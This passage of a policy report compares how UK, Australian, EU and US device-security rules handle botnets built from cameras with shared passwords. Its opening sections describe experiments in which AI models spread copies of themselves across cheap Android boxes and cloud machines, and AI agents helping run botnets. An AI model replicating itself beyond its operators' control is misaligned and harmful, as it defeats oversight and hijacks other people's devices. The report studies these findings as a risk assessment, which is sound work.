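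The researchers also wrote tools that handled much of the repetitive work, including most of the copying. They attribute the worm's success largely to this supporting software, so the result is weak evidence of what an unskilled person could do with the model alone. But such a person wouldn't have to write the software if someone else leaked it, as Jha did with Mirai. The Toronto team has withheld its code and many technical details for this reason.

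Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied whether a worm could spread without powerful computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that small models may be months away from spreading across products such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up an AI model, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps needed to spread, but made mistakes when carrying them out in sequence.

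*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tests in more detail. In one, the researchers divided a Google model with 26 billion parameters among 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it slowly. In another, the researchers placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model, reached all eight in four out of five trials, but none of the smaller open-weight models completed the process. Small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones, and their success rate at one set-up task rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

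Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the models had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons not to treat the result as a working worm.

The test machines needed no login because their debugging service was open, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), and Kimwolf has found plenty of real devices in the same condition. AI therefore contributed nothing to getting in. It could help afterwards, since a worm that carries its own model could work out how to use unfamiliar devices and would have no central server for the police to seize.

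Speed would also be a serious limit here. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days, and Red Code reports estimates of 28 to 51 hours for preparing devices with the 9-billion-parameter model. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though only on a simplified test.

### Does AI matter if the password is already known?

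AI probably adds little to attacks on devices with default passwords. Mirai's code is public, and a person who can't use it can rent a botnet. Guessing a factory login requires no reasoning, which may be why login guessing was among the parts of TuxBot that worked and why devices infected with ToxNetV2 can infect others without querying an AI model.

More attackers would not necessarily mean more hijacked cameras. Botnet operators already compete for the same weak devices, and TuxBot can detect and shut down Mirai and other rival malware on a device. A newcomer with an AI agent may therefore take many of its cameras from another botnet. The owners would hardly notice, although the new operator might attack different victims.

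One of the two main arguments on the other side is that AI brings in people who lack the skill or patience to run a botnet. Schmidt's account of the firewall attacks supports this, and in the Gemini case an agent took over routine work that would have put some people off. But the evidence is thin. TuxBot seems to come from an established criminal group, and experts built the Toronto worm. The incidents are better evidence that AI saves attackers time than that it turns beginners into attackers.

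The other argument is that AI could help attackers break into devices without default passwords. Shared passwords already seem to be a problem of particular brands and older devices, and known software flaws are a bigger risk. As shared passwords disappear, malware like Mirai will run out of targets, but an AI model that can turn newly published flaws into attacks will still find devices to exploit. The Toronto results make this plausible. Aisuru already spreads through newly found flaws, though, so skilled criminals could carry out this kind of attack without AI. AI would make these attacks cheaper and faster, and let more people carry them out.

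I would expect this second effect to grow as models improve.

### What experts expected from stronger AI

The closest thing to a measurement of AI's contribution is a survey about a different kind of attack, worms that destroy or encrypt data. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, estimate that two such worms from 2017 caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) in damage. They argue that the main obstacle to such worms is developing "elite exploits", which work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking on anything.

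Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records to estimate the risk in two scenarios. In the first, AI stopped improving. In the second, AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the models and use them without safeguards. The scenarios were otherwise the same, so comparing the estimates isolates AI's contribution.

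The second scenario roughly tripled the respondents' median estimate of the probability that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A separate model based on attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage estimated the increase in expected damage from the first major worm alone at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

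These numbers are rough because only 17 to 21 people took part in each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about some of the inputs, such as how willing states would be to launch such worms. The numbers are also estimates of how much damage AI would add if it reached a certain level, not evidence that it has.

The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that is much better at writing exploits than its predecessors. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the second scenario in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. When they wrote, no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available, so they didn't think the threshold had been met, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

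The estimates can't simply be applied to cameras. Attackers don't need an elite exploit to break into a camera with a default password, so AI has no such obstacle to remove. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers, until better security made this much harder. Cameras with factory passwords are still roughly as easy to attack as computers were then, and three young men were enough to build Mirai. The survey is more relevant to what could happen once connected devices are better protected.

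### AI's contribution in the example case

The AI agent's contribution differs between the three losses in the example case. It probably added little to the camera owners' loss. Even without the agent, a botnet would probably have found 20,000 cameras that shared a default password and were reachable from the internet, and the owners would have had similar costs for extra traffic and cleanup.

The shop's loss is more closely tied to this particular attacker, since another botnet operator would have had no special reason to choose that shop. Without the agent, the attacker might have given up or rented enough devices to do the same damage. A court might never learn the facts that would show how likely each outcome was, such as how much money the attacker had and how determined they were.

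If another botnet had hijacked the camera, the family might not have lost the €2,000, because most operators benefit from keeping a camera working and its owner unsuspecting, and so have little reason to wipe the videos. But that makes the attacker's decision to wipe them important. The AI agent contributed to this loss only if the attacker couldn't have taken over the camera without it, or if the agent itself caused the deletion.

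The shared password contributed to all three losses, probably more than the agent did. Without it, the agent would have needed another way into the cameras. In VEXAIoT and the Toronto experiment, AI often found a way in, but the researchers had made sure that one existed. As AI gets better at finding such weaknesses in ordinary products, a unique password will provide less protection on its own.

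## What do the UK and Australia require of device makers?

The UK has banned the sale of new consumer devices with a shared default password since April 29, 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations. Device makers must also publish a way to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. Nearly identical rules took effect in Australia in 2026.

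All three requirements began as voluntary advice. The UK government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines in 2018, and the European standards body ETSI built on it in EN 303 645, a 2020 standard with 13 baseline requirements for consumer devices. This history comes from *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK made only the first three of the 13 requirements compulsory. One of the other ten is to close network services a device doesn't need, which would help against botnets like Kimwolf that get in through an open debugging service.

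### Which passwords pass

Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations 2023, a password must be either "unique per product" or "defined by the user of the product". A unique password must also be hard to guess. It can't come from a counter or from publicly available information, and it can't be "otherwise guessable in a manner unacceptable as part of good industry practice". The test for good practice is what a skilled and experienced cryptographer would do. Applied to a camera, the rule works like this:

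| Login on the camera | Result |
|---|---|
| "admin123" on every unit | Fails |
| "password1" on one unit, "password2" on the next | Fails, because only a counter changes |
| The unit's serial number | Fails |
| A code derived from the serial number with a secret key and an accepted method | Passes |
| A random password on a label, different for each unit | Passes |
| The owner has to choose a password during setup | Passes |

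The rule covers a device's hardware and its pre-installed software. A camera should therefore fail if it has a unique password in its app but a shared, hidden Telnet password of the kind Mirai used.

The ban on guessable passwords applies only to passwords the maker sets, so a camera still complies if its owner picks "123456". The rule also doesn't require a device to have a password at all, so a TV box with an open debugging service and no login seems to comply.

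The wording also exempts a device in its "factory default state", meaning its condition after assembly or a factory reset. A maker can therefore ship every camera with the same login if setup replaces it. This is reasonable if the owner sets up the camera immediately, but a camera left plugged in for a day without setup could still be exposed, since Mirai needed only minutes to infect a device. A maker might argue that a camera that works without setup never leaves its default state. The regulator would probably reject this argument because it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

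### Reporting flaws and stating an update period

Device makers must publish at least one contact for reporting security problems. They must also state when a person who reports a problem will receive an acknowledgement and updates. They must provide this information free, in English and without asking for personal details.

The maker has to publish a minimum support period for updates, with an end date. It can extend the period later but not shorten it. If it sells the device on its own website, the date must be as prominent as the main product information.

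Neither rule sets a security standard for the device itself. The Regulations set no minimum support period, so a maker could meet the publication rule by stating a very short one. A contact address helps researchers report flaws to the maker, but the rule doesn't include a deadline for fixing them. These gaps matter because known software flaws are a bigger risk than factory passwords.

A maker can also comply by following the matching parts of EN 303 645 or, for flaw reporting, an international standard. Since an amendment following a November 2025 debate, the UK has accepted a valid Japanese or Singaporean security label too. The minister Kanishka Narayan argued that both countries' schemes rest on the same ETSI standard, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025).

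### Who has to comply

The Act applies to manufacturers, importers and distributors, including retailers. A company that puts its own brand on a camera made by someone else counts as a manufacturer. If a product has several manufacturers, each must meet the requirements.

The Regulations impose the three security requirements on manufacturers only. Importers and retailers may not sell a device without a statement of compliance, or one that they know or believe breaks the rules. If they learn of a possible problem, they have to contact the manufacturer and, if the manufacturer seems unlikely to fix it, try to stop further sales. A retailer that sells a noncompliant camera in good faith, with a false statement of compliance from the manufacturer, may have broken no rule.

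The statement of compliance names the product, its batch, its manufacturers and its support period. It also includes the manufacturer's declaration that, in its opinion, it has met the requirements. The device does not need independent testing. Manufacturers and importers must keep the statement for ten years, or for the support period if that is longer. Government guidance, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, allows a digital statement as long as it accompanies the product.

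The rules cover cameras, routers, smart TVs and phones. They exclude desktop and laptop computers, tablets that can't use mobile networks, medical devices, smart meters, electric vehicle charge points and, since February 2025, most vehicles. They do cover computers designed only for children under 14. Some products supplied in Northern Ireland fall outside the rules because EU law applies to them there.

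UK law covers a product sold to a business if identical products are sold to consumers, and Global Compliance News' *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime* (2025) warns suppliers not to assume that selling to businesses exempts them. Devices made only for businesses are exempt. The UK government has proposed a code of practice for these devices, according to techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026).

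### Penalties and compensation

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law. It can issue notices ordering a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it. Ignoring a notice is a criminal offence punishable by a fine. OPSS normally has to give at least ten days' warning, but it can order an urgent stop or recall without warning. An appeal suspends the notice until a tribunal decides, so a company could keep selling an insecure camera in the meantime.

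A recall notice can go to the importer or retailer even when the manufacturer caused the problem, which helps if the manufacturer is abroad and doesn't respond. If nobody acts, the government can organize the recall itself and pay customers who return their devices.

OPSS can also impose a penalty without going to a criminal court. The maximum is £10 million or, for companies with worldwide revenue above £250 million, 4% of that revenue. A company that doesn't fix the problem by the payment deadline can owe up to £20,000 more for each further day. OPSS is more likely to impose a penalty where doing so would remove a company's gain from breaking the rules or deter others, according to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024).

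Penalties under the Act go into the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account, and none of the money goes to victims. The Act's only compensation scheme is for businesses that receive a stop or recall notice over a breach that never happened.

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has no clause giving victims a right to sue when a device maker breaches it. Parliament had already included such a right for breaches by telecoms providers in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, under the heading "Civil liability for contravention of security duties". English courts sometimes infer a right to sue from a law that doesn't mention one, but they are unlikely to do so here because the 2022 Act has its own system of penalties. Victims may still have a claim against the device maker on other legal grounds.

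If the cameras in the example case had been sold in the UK, the manufacturer could have faced a penalty of several times the total loss of €1,302,000 because the cameras shared a password. None of that penalty would have gone to the online shop. The camera owners might have been paid for returning their cameras in a government recall, but the family's €2,000 would not have been covered.

### Has the law worked?

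The most detailed survey of manufacturers was done just before the law took effect. Between November 2023 and April 2024, researchers working for DSIT identified 394 manufacturers, but only 33 took part. Seventeen (52%) already met the password rule for all their products, and 19 (58%) had a contact for reporting flaws. Only nine (27%) had published an update period for every product. Most expected to comply in time, and they generally found the rules easy to implement, except the one on update periods.

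The researchers also checked public information on 70 companies. They judged 32 at least somewhat compliant on passwords and 24 on flaw reporting. For 34, they couldn't find out whether the company had published an update period.

These figures can't show what the law achieved, because there is no later survey to compare them with. Some manufacturers may have changed their products because the law was coming, while others may already have been following the 2018 code. The survey probably also overstates compliance. Some companies refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting they didn't comply, and sellers without published contact details were hard to reach.

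One yearly count of flaw-reporting policies includes data from after the start date. Moor (2026), writing for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, reports that 40.53% of 491 manufacturers worldwide had a way for people to report flaws in 2025, up from 35.59% in 2024. The study also sampled popular products at 15 large retailers, and at three UK retailers every manufacturer in the sample had a reporting policy.

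Moor calls this "the direct impact" of the UK rules. The rules may well have helped, since the three retailers with a perfect score were all in the UK, which requires such policies. But the global share had been rising for years before the law, and manufacturers were also preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and Australia's rules. Large shops tend to stock well-known brands, which may have had policies already. Figures for the same three retailers from before 2024 would be stronger evidence, especially alongside figures for similar shops in countries without such a law. Even this comparison could miss part of the effect, because a manufacturer that changes its products for the UK may sell the same version everywhere.

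The count also doesn't measure protection against botnets. Publishing an email address is much easier than giving every camera its own password, and neither study measured whether fewer devices were being hijacked. Even perfect compliance in the UK might do little to protect a British company from attack, since most of the cameras in a botnet could be in other countries, as they were with Mirai.

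### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has been mild. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* counts more than 100 product assessments and checks of more than 200 manufacturers' flaw-reporting policies. OPSS bought devices to test, advised businesses and ran a consumer campaign. The report describes the year's work as partly "building evidence for future enforcement", and its section on connected devices mentions no penalties or formal notices.

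This is a small sample compared with the 1,024 connected products identified in the DSIT study, which didn't cover the whole market. The report also doesn't give the share of devices that passed. If OPSS published the pass rate for each rule, it would be the most direct evidence yet of whether companies comply.

OPSS's list of enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 includes actions on construction products, toys and foaming soap but none under the 2022 Act. Its policy is to publish formal action, so it probably took none under the Act in those six months. The law firm CMS describes OPSS's approach to cybersecurity so far as proportionate and pragmatic.

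The case for enforcing the rules slowly is that they are new, some manufacturers were unsure which products they covered, and advice may fix an honest mistake faster than a legal dispute. That case is weaker for a company that knowingly sells cameras with "admin123" as the password. The £10 million maximum penalty won't deter that company if it doesn't expect OPSS to use it.

The UK government is conducting an interim review of how the law works. The Regulations require a first report within five years of April 2024. In August 2026 officials were still asking manufacturers, importers and retailers about costs, problems and how to respond to the Cyber Resilience Act, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026), a notice for a discussion hosted by the IoT Security Foundation. The notice contains no findings, so any judgement about the law's success is still provisional.

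### Old devices and online marketplaces

The law does not cover the millions of devices that were already in people's homes when it took effect. A camera bought in 2022 can keep its shared password for as long as it works, and these rules do not require the manufacturer to replace it.

Second-hand sales are also exempt, although a device that its manufacturer has reconditioned counts as new. In tests by Which?, a British consumer organization, hackers easily broke into an old Virgin Media router that no longer received updates and found a way to retrieve password information. Which? also found a baby monitor still listed on second-hand marketplaces after its brand had stopped selling it in early 2020, with an app last updated in 2016. The government can remove the second-hand exemption through regulations, without a new act. Removing it would be hard on private shops that sell used electronics,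 since they can't change a device's software, but it could at least keep the worst models off their shelves.

Online marketplaces are a bigger problem for new devices. The Act has no separate category for platforms that host other companies' listings. A seller in China that offers cameras to British buyers has to comply, but OPSS may find it hard to collect a fine from it. Of the 416 brands in the DSIT study, 368 were available on third-party marketplaces.

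In the first two days after the law took effect, Which? searched eBay, Amazon and Temu and found hundreds of smart gadgets that seemed to break it. *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* reports that many were unbranded devices from Chinese manufacturing centres. Some better-known companies weren't ready either. Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?* reports that almost a quarter of smart brands had no public update policy in the law's first days. Two days is too short to judge the law by, though Parliament had passed it 16 months earlier.

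OPSS can get listings removed. In November 2025, it served notices on two Chinese toy sellers over choking hazards, and AliExpress and OnBuy took the products down. It has also pressed platforms to remove tens of thousands of potentially non-compliant baby products. It could do the same for insecure cameras, but it would have to find them first, and a product photo doesn't show whether cameras share a password. Buyers are unlikely to identify them. In a survey for OPSS, almost half of respondents couldn't accurately define an online marketplace, and many assumed that anything for sale on one was safe.

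The UK government wants to make online marketplaces responsible too. A 2025 law on product regulation allows new duties to be imposed on them, and the government published its proposals in March 2026. Marketplaces would have to design their sites so that sellers can clearly show safety information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The government is also collecting evidence on security weaknesses in products that contain AI. But the proposals mainly concern product safety, and it isn't clear that they would require a marketplace to check a camera's password.

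### Australia's version

Australia replaced a voluntary code from 2020 with binding rules, which took effect on March 4, 2026 after a 12-month transition. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices* states that the rules closely follow the UK Regulations and the first three principles of EN 303 645. The password test is the same as the UK's, including the exemption for a device in its factory default state. As in the UK, manufacturers must publish an update period but can choose its length.

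The two systems differ more in which devices they cover and what happens to companies that break the rules:

| | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| New devices covered | All sold since April 29, 2024, including older stock | Those made from March 4, 2026 |
| Smartphones | Covered | Excluded |
| Statement of compliance | Kept for at least 10 years | Kept for at least 5 years |
| Formal orders | Compliance, stop and recall notices | Compliance, stop and recall notices |
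| Further pressure | Penalties of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, plus daily penalties | Public naming after a company ignores a recall notice; the government's factsheet lists no fines |

The most important difference for buyers is probably how the two countries treat old stock. In the UK, manufacturers and industry associations warned DSIT's researchers that companies might have to scrap products already in warehouses and shops. Australia avoids this waste by exempting existing stock, but a camera made in February 2026 with a shared password can legally stay on sale until someone buys it. The exemption is not entirely secure, because it comes from the department's guidance and the act itself seems to cover existing stock (Pascoe, Cheung and Tjeuw, 2026, *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*).

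Australia is stricter than the UK with importers in one respect. If a manufacturer has no place of business in Australia, the importer counts as the manufacturer and takes on its duties. A British importer can often rely on the manufacturer's statement.

It is too early to know whether the Australian rules work. Six weeks after they began, Pascoe and colleagues reported that some businesses had only just heard of them and even prepared companies found the paperwork harder than expected. The department plans to work with companies before it takes formal action, much as OPSS has done. If that fails, it will have less leverage than OPSS because its enforcement powers don't include fines.

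## What do EU product rules require?

The EU has two sets of security rules for connected devices. Rules for radio equipment have applied since August 1, 2025, and the broader Cyber Resilience Act replaces them on December 11, 2027. Both cover more than the UK law, which deals only with passwords, contact addresses and update periods. Most of the Act will not yet apply in spring 2027, when the example case is set, so only the radio rules and the Act's reporting duty will apply to the hijacked cameras.

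### The radio equipment rules

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive sets conditions for selling products that use radio, including wifi and Bluetooth. Delegated Regulation 2022/30 made three security requirements apply to many of these products. According to BSI's *Radio equipment directive cybersecurity testing for radio products*, a product must not harm the network or misuse its resources, must protect users' personal data and privacy, and must have features that protect against fraud.

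The network requirement is well suited to botnets, because a camera that joins a DDoS attack mostly harms people other than its owner. The UK rules have no equivalent requirement.

The Directive covers only products with a radio function. The testing company Element's *Cybersecurity and the RED* explains that the whole of such a product must be secure, not just its radio link. A wifi camera with a shared Telnet password would therefore probably break the rules even if its wifi connection were secure. The rules do not cover a video recorder that connects only by cable, although Mirai could infect it just as easily.

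The rules also apply in Northern Ireland, according to the UK government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet*. The EU postponed their start by a year from August 2024 so that standards bodies could write the technical details. The IoT Security Foundation's *European Union Radio Equipment Directive EU RED Executive Brief* (2025) lists a ban on EU sales as a possible consequence for companies that don't comply.

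### Why following the standard may not be enough

The three legal requirements are very general and don't mention passwords. The details are in EN 18031, a three-part European standard from 2024. If the Commission lists a standard like this in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This presumption of conformity lets device makers assess their own products and requires an authority that disagrees to show what is wrong.

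The European Commission (2025) listed EN 18031 in January 2025 with restrictions. Under one of them, a product gets no presumption of conformity if its maker applies the standard's password clauses in a way that allows the user "not to set and use any password". This restriction applies to all three parts of the standard, according to *Guia aplicacion EN 18031*, a guide from Spain's digital ministry.

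Without this restriction, a camera could have met the standard even if its owner skipped a step during setup and left it with no login protection. The law would then have presumed that a camera open to anyone was secure. Many owners would probably skip the step if they could.

The restriction does not ban such a camera, but its maker must have an independent body assess whether it is secure in some other way. Most makers will probably find it cheaper to require the owner to set a password. The restriction is stricter than the UK rule, which doesn't require a device to have a password.

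### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers almost all hardware and software that connects to a device or network, with or without a radio. It excludes some products that have their own rules, such as medical devices and most vehicles. Its security requirements never mention passwords either, but they are broad enough to cover several weaknesses that the UK rules miss:

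| Weakness | UK rules | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Same password on every unit | Banned | Conflicts with the duties to ship secure default settings and prevent unauthorised access |
| Debugging service open without a login | Not covered | Conflicts with the same duties and with the duty to limit ways in |
| Known flaw that attackers could use, unpatched when the product goes on the market | Not covered | Banned |
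| Security updates that end after one year | Allowed if the maker publishes the end date | Allowed only if people are expected to use the product for no longer than that |

Products must also minimise their negative effect on services provided by other devices. Like the network requirement in the radio rules, this requirement protects people who never bought the product.

The broad wording makes it harder for makers to check whether they comply. A British maker can check its passwords against a short legal test, whereas an EU maker has to do a risk assessment and decide which protections are "appropriate". The EU maker can also conclude that a requirement doesn't apply to its product if it clearly justifies this in its technical documents. A maker of cheap cameras might try to use this flexibility, but it's hard to see how it could justify a shared password on an internet-connected camera.

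The Act also requires makers to deal with security flaws throughout a support period, which must match the time people are expected to use the product and normally last at least five years. Routers often stay in use for longer, so their makers should support them for longer. Updates must be free, and on consumer products they should normally install automatically unless the owner turns this off. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends.

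Automatic updates could matter more than the password rule because they also fix software flaws, as Deutsche Telekom's did for its customers' routers in 2016. Five years of support is still short for a device that may stay in use for ten. When support ends, the Act only encourages makers to release their source code so others can maintain the product.

### Stricter checks for routers and cameras

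Makers of most products can assess their own compliance. The Act has a stricter category of "important" products, and the first of its two classes includes routers, security cameras, baby monitors and smart door locks.

A maker of security cameras can assess its own product if it fully applies a standard that the Commission has listed under the Act, or an equivalent official specification or certification scheme. Otherwise, an independent body has to assess the camera. Only a second class of products, which includes firewalls, always requires independent assessment.

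Android TV boxes probably fall outside both classes. Operating systems are in the first class, but a product isn't in that class just because it contains one. This is unfortunate, since Kimwolf has shown that insecure Android devices can cause a lot of harm. The Commission can add product types to the list.

### Importers, retailers and marketplaces

An importer may bring only products that meet EU rules onto the EU market. It must check that the maker has assessed the product, prepared the technical documents and attached the CE mark, the maker's declaration that the product meets those rules. If the importer has reason to believe that a camera is insecure, it must not sell the camera and must correct, withdraw or recall units already on the market.

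A retailer must check that a product has the CE mark and the required information. It doesn't have to test the product, but it must stop selling it if information it already has gives it reason to believe the product breaks the rules. A retailer or importer that sells a camera under its own brand has all the duties of a manufacturer.

Online marketplaces are a gap, as they are in the UK. A platform that only connects buyers and sellers has no duties under the Act, although the preamble says it should "strive to cooperate" with authorities. If a family orders an unbranded camera directly from a seller on another continent, there may be no importer in the EU for an authority to pursue.

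### Orders and fines

Each EU country chooses one or more authorities to enforce the Act. An authority that finds an insecure product can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't act, the authority can ban the product in its own country and notify the others. If neither the Commission nor another country objects within three months, every EU country has to take measures against the product. A camera maker therefore can't avoid the ban just by moving its sales to a country with a less active authority.

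The maximum fine depends on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Maker breaks the security, support or reporting rules | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue |
| Importer or retailer fails in its duties | €10 million or 2% |
| Company gives an authority misleading information | €5 million or 1% |

The EU's fixed maximum fine is higher than the UK's £10 million, but the UK's maximum of 4% of revenue could cost a very large company more. The Act encourages countries to consider spending the money from fines on cybersecurity, but does not direct any of it to victims.

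### The duty to report exploited flaws

One part of the Act is already in force. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out three steps:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
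| General information and a first assessment | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |

Makers also have to report severe security incidents, such as a break-in that lets an attacker put malware into official updates. All reports go through a single online platform to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team. The reports aren't public, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help other attackers. The maker must tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team can inform them instead.

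A shared factory password probably counts as a vulnerability that makers have to report. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and its preamble lists weaknesses in "identification and authentication functions" as an example. Once a maker has reliable evidence that a botnet is logging in to its cameras with the factory password, it has 24 hours to send the warning.

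The word "aware" weakens the duty. Owners rarely notice a hijacking, so they rarely report one to the maker. Some makers may not be able to find out quickly either. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State argues in The IT Nerd (2026), *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates*, that many companies lack accurate lists of the software in their products. Finite State sells help with complying with the Act, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but Censys's finding that many devices still run a web server abandoned in 2005 gives his claim some support. The Act requires makers to keep such lists, which would make flaws easier to find, but only for products that go on the market from December 2027, 15 months after the duty to report flaws started.

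It is too early to say how well reporting works. The platform was not yet available on September 3, according to *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), so makers had little or no time to practise. It was running by September 14, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). There seem to be no published figures on how many reports it has received. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform are due by September 2028.

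There is also little to force companies to report for now. Only the Act's reporting duty and its rules on independent assessment bodies start before December 11, 2027, so on a plain reading, the fines for failing to report don't start until that date.

### Could the dates still change?

In early September 2026, Brombach still gave December 2027 as the date for full application. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the radio rules on December 11, 2027, to coincide with full application, so that makers don't have to follow two overlapping sets of security rules.

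The repeal of the radio rules has a fixed date, so a simplification law that delayed the Act would have to delay the repeal too. Otherwise, new cameras would have no specific EU security rules until the Act applied. The radio rules started a year late because the standards weren't ready, and the Act also depends on new standards.

### Devices already in people's homes

The Act's security requirements do not apply to units that were on the EU market before December 11, 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. A camera that the importer has supplied to a shop by then can probably stay on sale with its old password, as in Australia. New units of the same model have to comply.

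The reporting duty does cover older devices. The maker of a camera from 2022 has to report that attackers are exploiting it and warn its users, but the Act doesn't require the maker to fix it. The final report is due only after a fix or other corrective measure is available, so a maker that never offers one may never have to send that report. A warning is still better than nothing, but it may not reach owners who never registered their camera, and it won't help much if the password can't be changed.

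### Can victims or consumer groups sue under the Act?

The Act doesn't give individual victims a right to compensation. Its preamble refers to the EU's Product Liability Directive, a separate law on claims for harm caused by defective products.

When a breach harms many consumers, an approved organisation can bring one case on their behalf, called a representative action. This suits small losses like the €15 per camera owner in the example case. But this option starts only in December 2027 and covers only consumers, so an online shop, as a business, can't use it to recover its €1 million.

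### Objections and replies

The Act could be expensive for small companies. They have to assess risks, write technical documents and provide years of free updates, and some must also pay an independent body to assess their products. According to the Act's preamble, translating documents alone may be a significant cost. To ease the burden, the Act lets small companies use a simpler documentation form, requires lower assessment fees for them, and exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

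These measures reduce the paperwork more than the engineering costs. Providing years of updates is probably the larger burden, particularly for a company that sells cheap cameras at a small profit. Some of those companies may leave the market or raise their prices. This isn't necessarily a bad result, since the low price of an insecure camera doesn't cover the harm to people attacked by botnets that use it.

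Many devices contain open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free. Volunteers can't reasonably provide five years of support to every company that copies their code, and requiring them to do so might discourage people from writing open-source software. The Act therefore exempts people who contribute code to other people's projects, as well as open-source software that its makers do not earn money from. Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use, such as some foundations, have lighter duties and can't be fined.

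This is a fairly good approach because it makes the company that sells the device responsible. A camera maker has to check the free software it uses, fix any flaws it finds and share the fixes with the people who maintain the software. The line between free and commercial projects could still cause disputes. For example, charging for technical support can make a project commercial if the price exceeds the actual costs.

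Authorities may not have enough staff to enforce these rules. The Act requires countries to give them adequate money and skilled people. It also requires authorities to carry out coordinated checks of particular types of product, in which inspectors can pose as ordinary buyers. These checks are better than waiting for complaints, but the Act doesn't specify how many products authorities must check. The UK's regulator has been slow to enforce a law with far fewer requirements, which is not encouraging.

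Independent assessment bodies could be another bottleneck. If the standards for routers and security cameras aren't ready by December 2027, every maker of these products will need an independent assessment at about the same time. According to the preamble, countries should try to have enough assessment bodies in place before then to avoid a bottleneck.

### Which rules apply in the example case?

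The cameras in the example case are newly sold in the EU in spring 2027. If they have wifi or another radio function, as most home cameras do, the radio equipment rules apply. The shared password probably violates those rules, because it exposes the owners' videos and lets attackers use the cameras against other people's services. If the cameras connect only by cable, neither set of security requirements applies.

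Selling the same model a year later would make a large difference:

| | Placed on the market in spring 2027 | Placed on the market in spring 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules | Radio equipment rules, if the camera has a radio | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Who can act | National authority for radio equipment | National authority for the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Maximum fine for the password | Set by national law | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue |
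| Duty to report the attack | Yes, but apparently without fines | Yes, with fines |
| Minimum support period | None | Normally five years |
| Consumer groups can sue under the Act | No | Yes |

In 2027, the authority in each country where the cameras are on sale can act, even if the shop is based in another country. It could order the maker to fix the cameras or stop selling them and, if the maker is outside the EU, turn to the importer. When the Act replaces the radio rules, the authority will keep this power over equipment that went on the market between August 1, 2025 and December 10, 2027, so an investigation could continue into 2028 or later.

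The maker would also have to report the exploited password and warn the 20,000 owners as soon as it learned of the botnet. A warning sent before the attacker used the cameras could prevent some of the damage. A quick software update that replaced the password would help more, but the reporting duty doesn't require one.

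## How does the United States regulate insecure devices?

The United States has no general federal law that sets security requirements for consumer cameras or routers. It instead has a few state laws, lawsuits by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a voluntary label that isn't on any product yet, and a 2026 ban on new foreign-made routers. In *Comparative Analysis of National and Regional Product Cybersecurity Frameworks*, Roberts (2026) compares seven countries and the EU and calls the U.S. and Canada outliers because most of the others have rules in force or a fixed start date. The three unfinished U.S. purchasing rules in that comparison would apply only to companies that sell to the federal government.

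### California's password law

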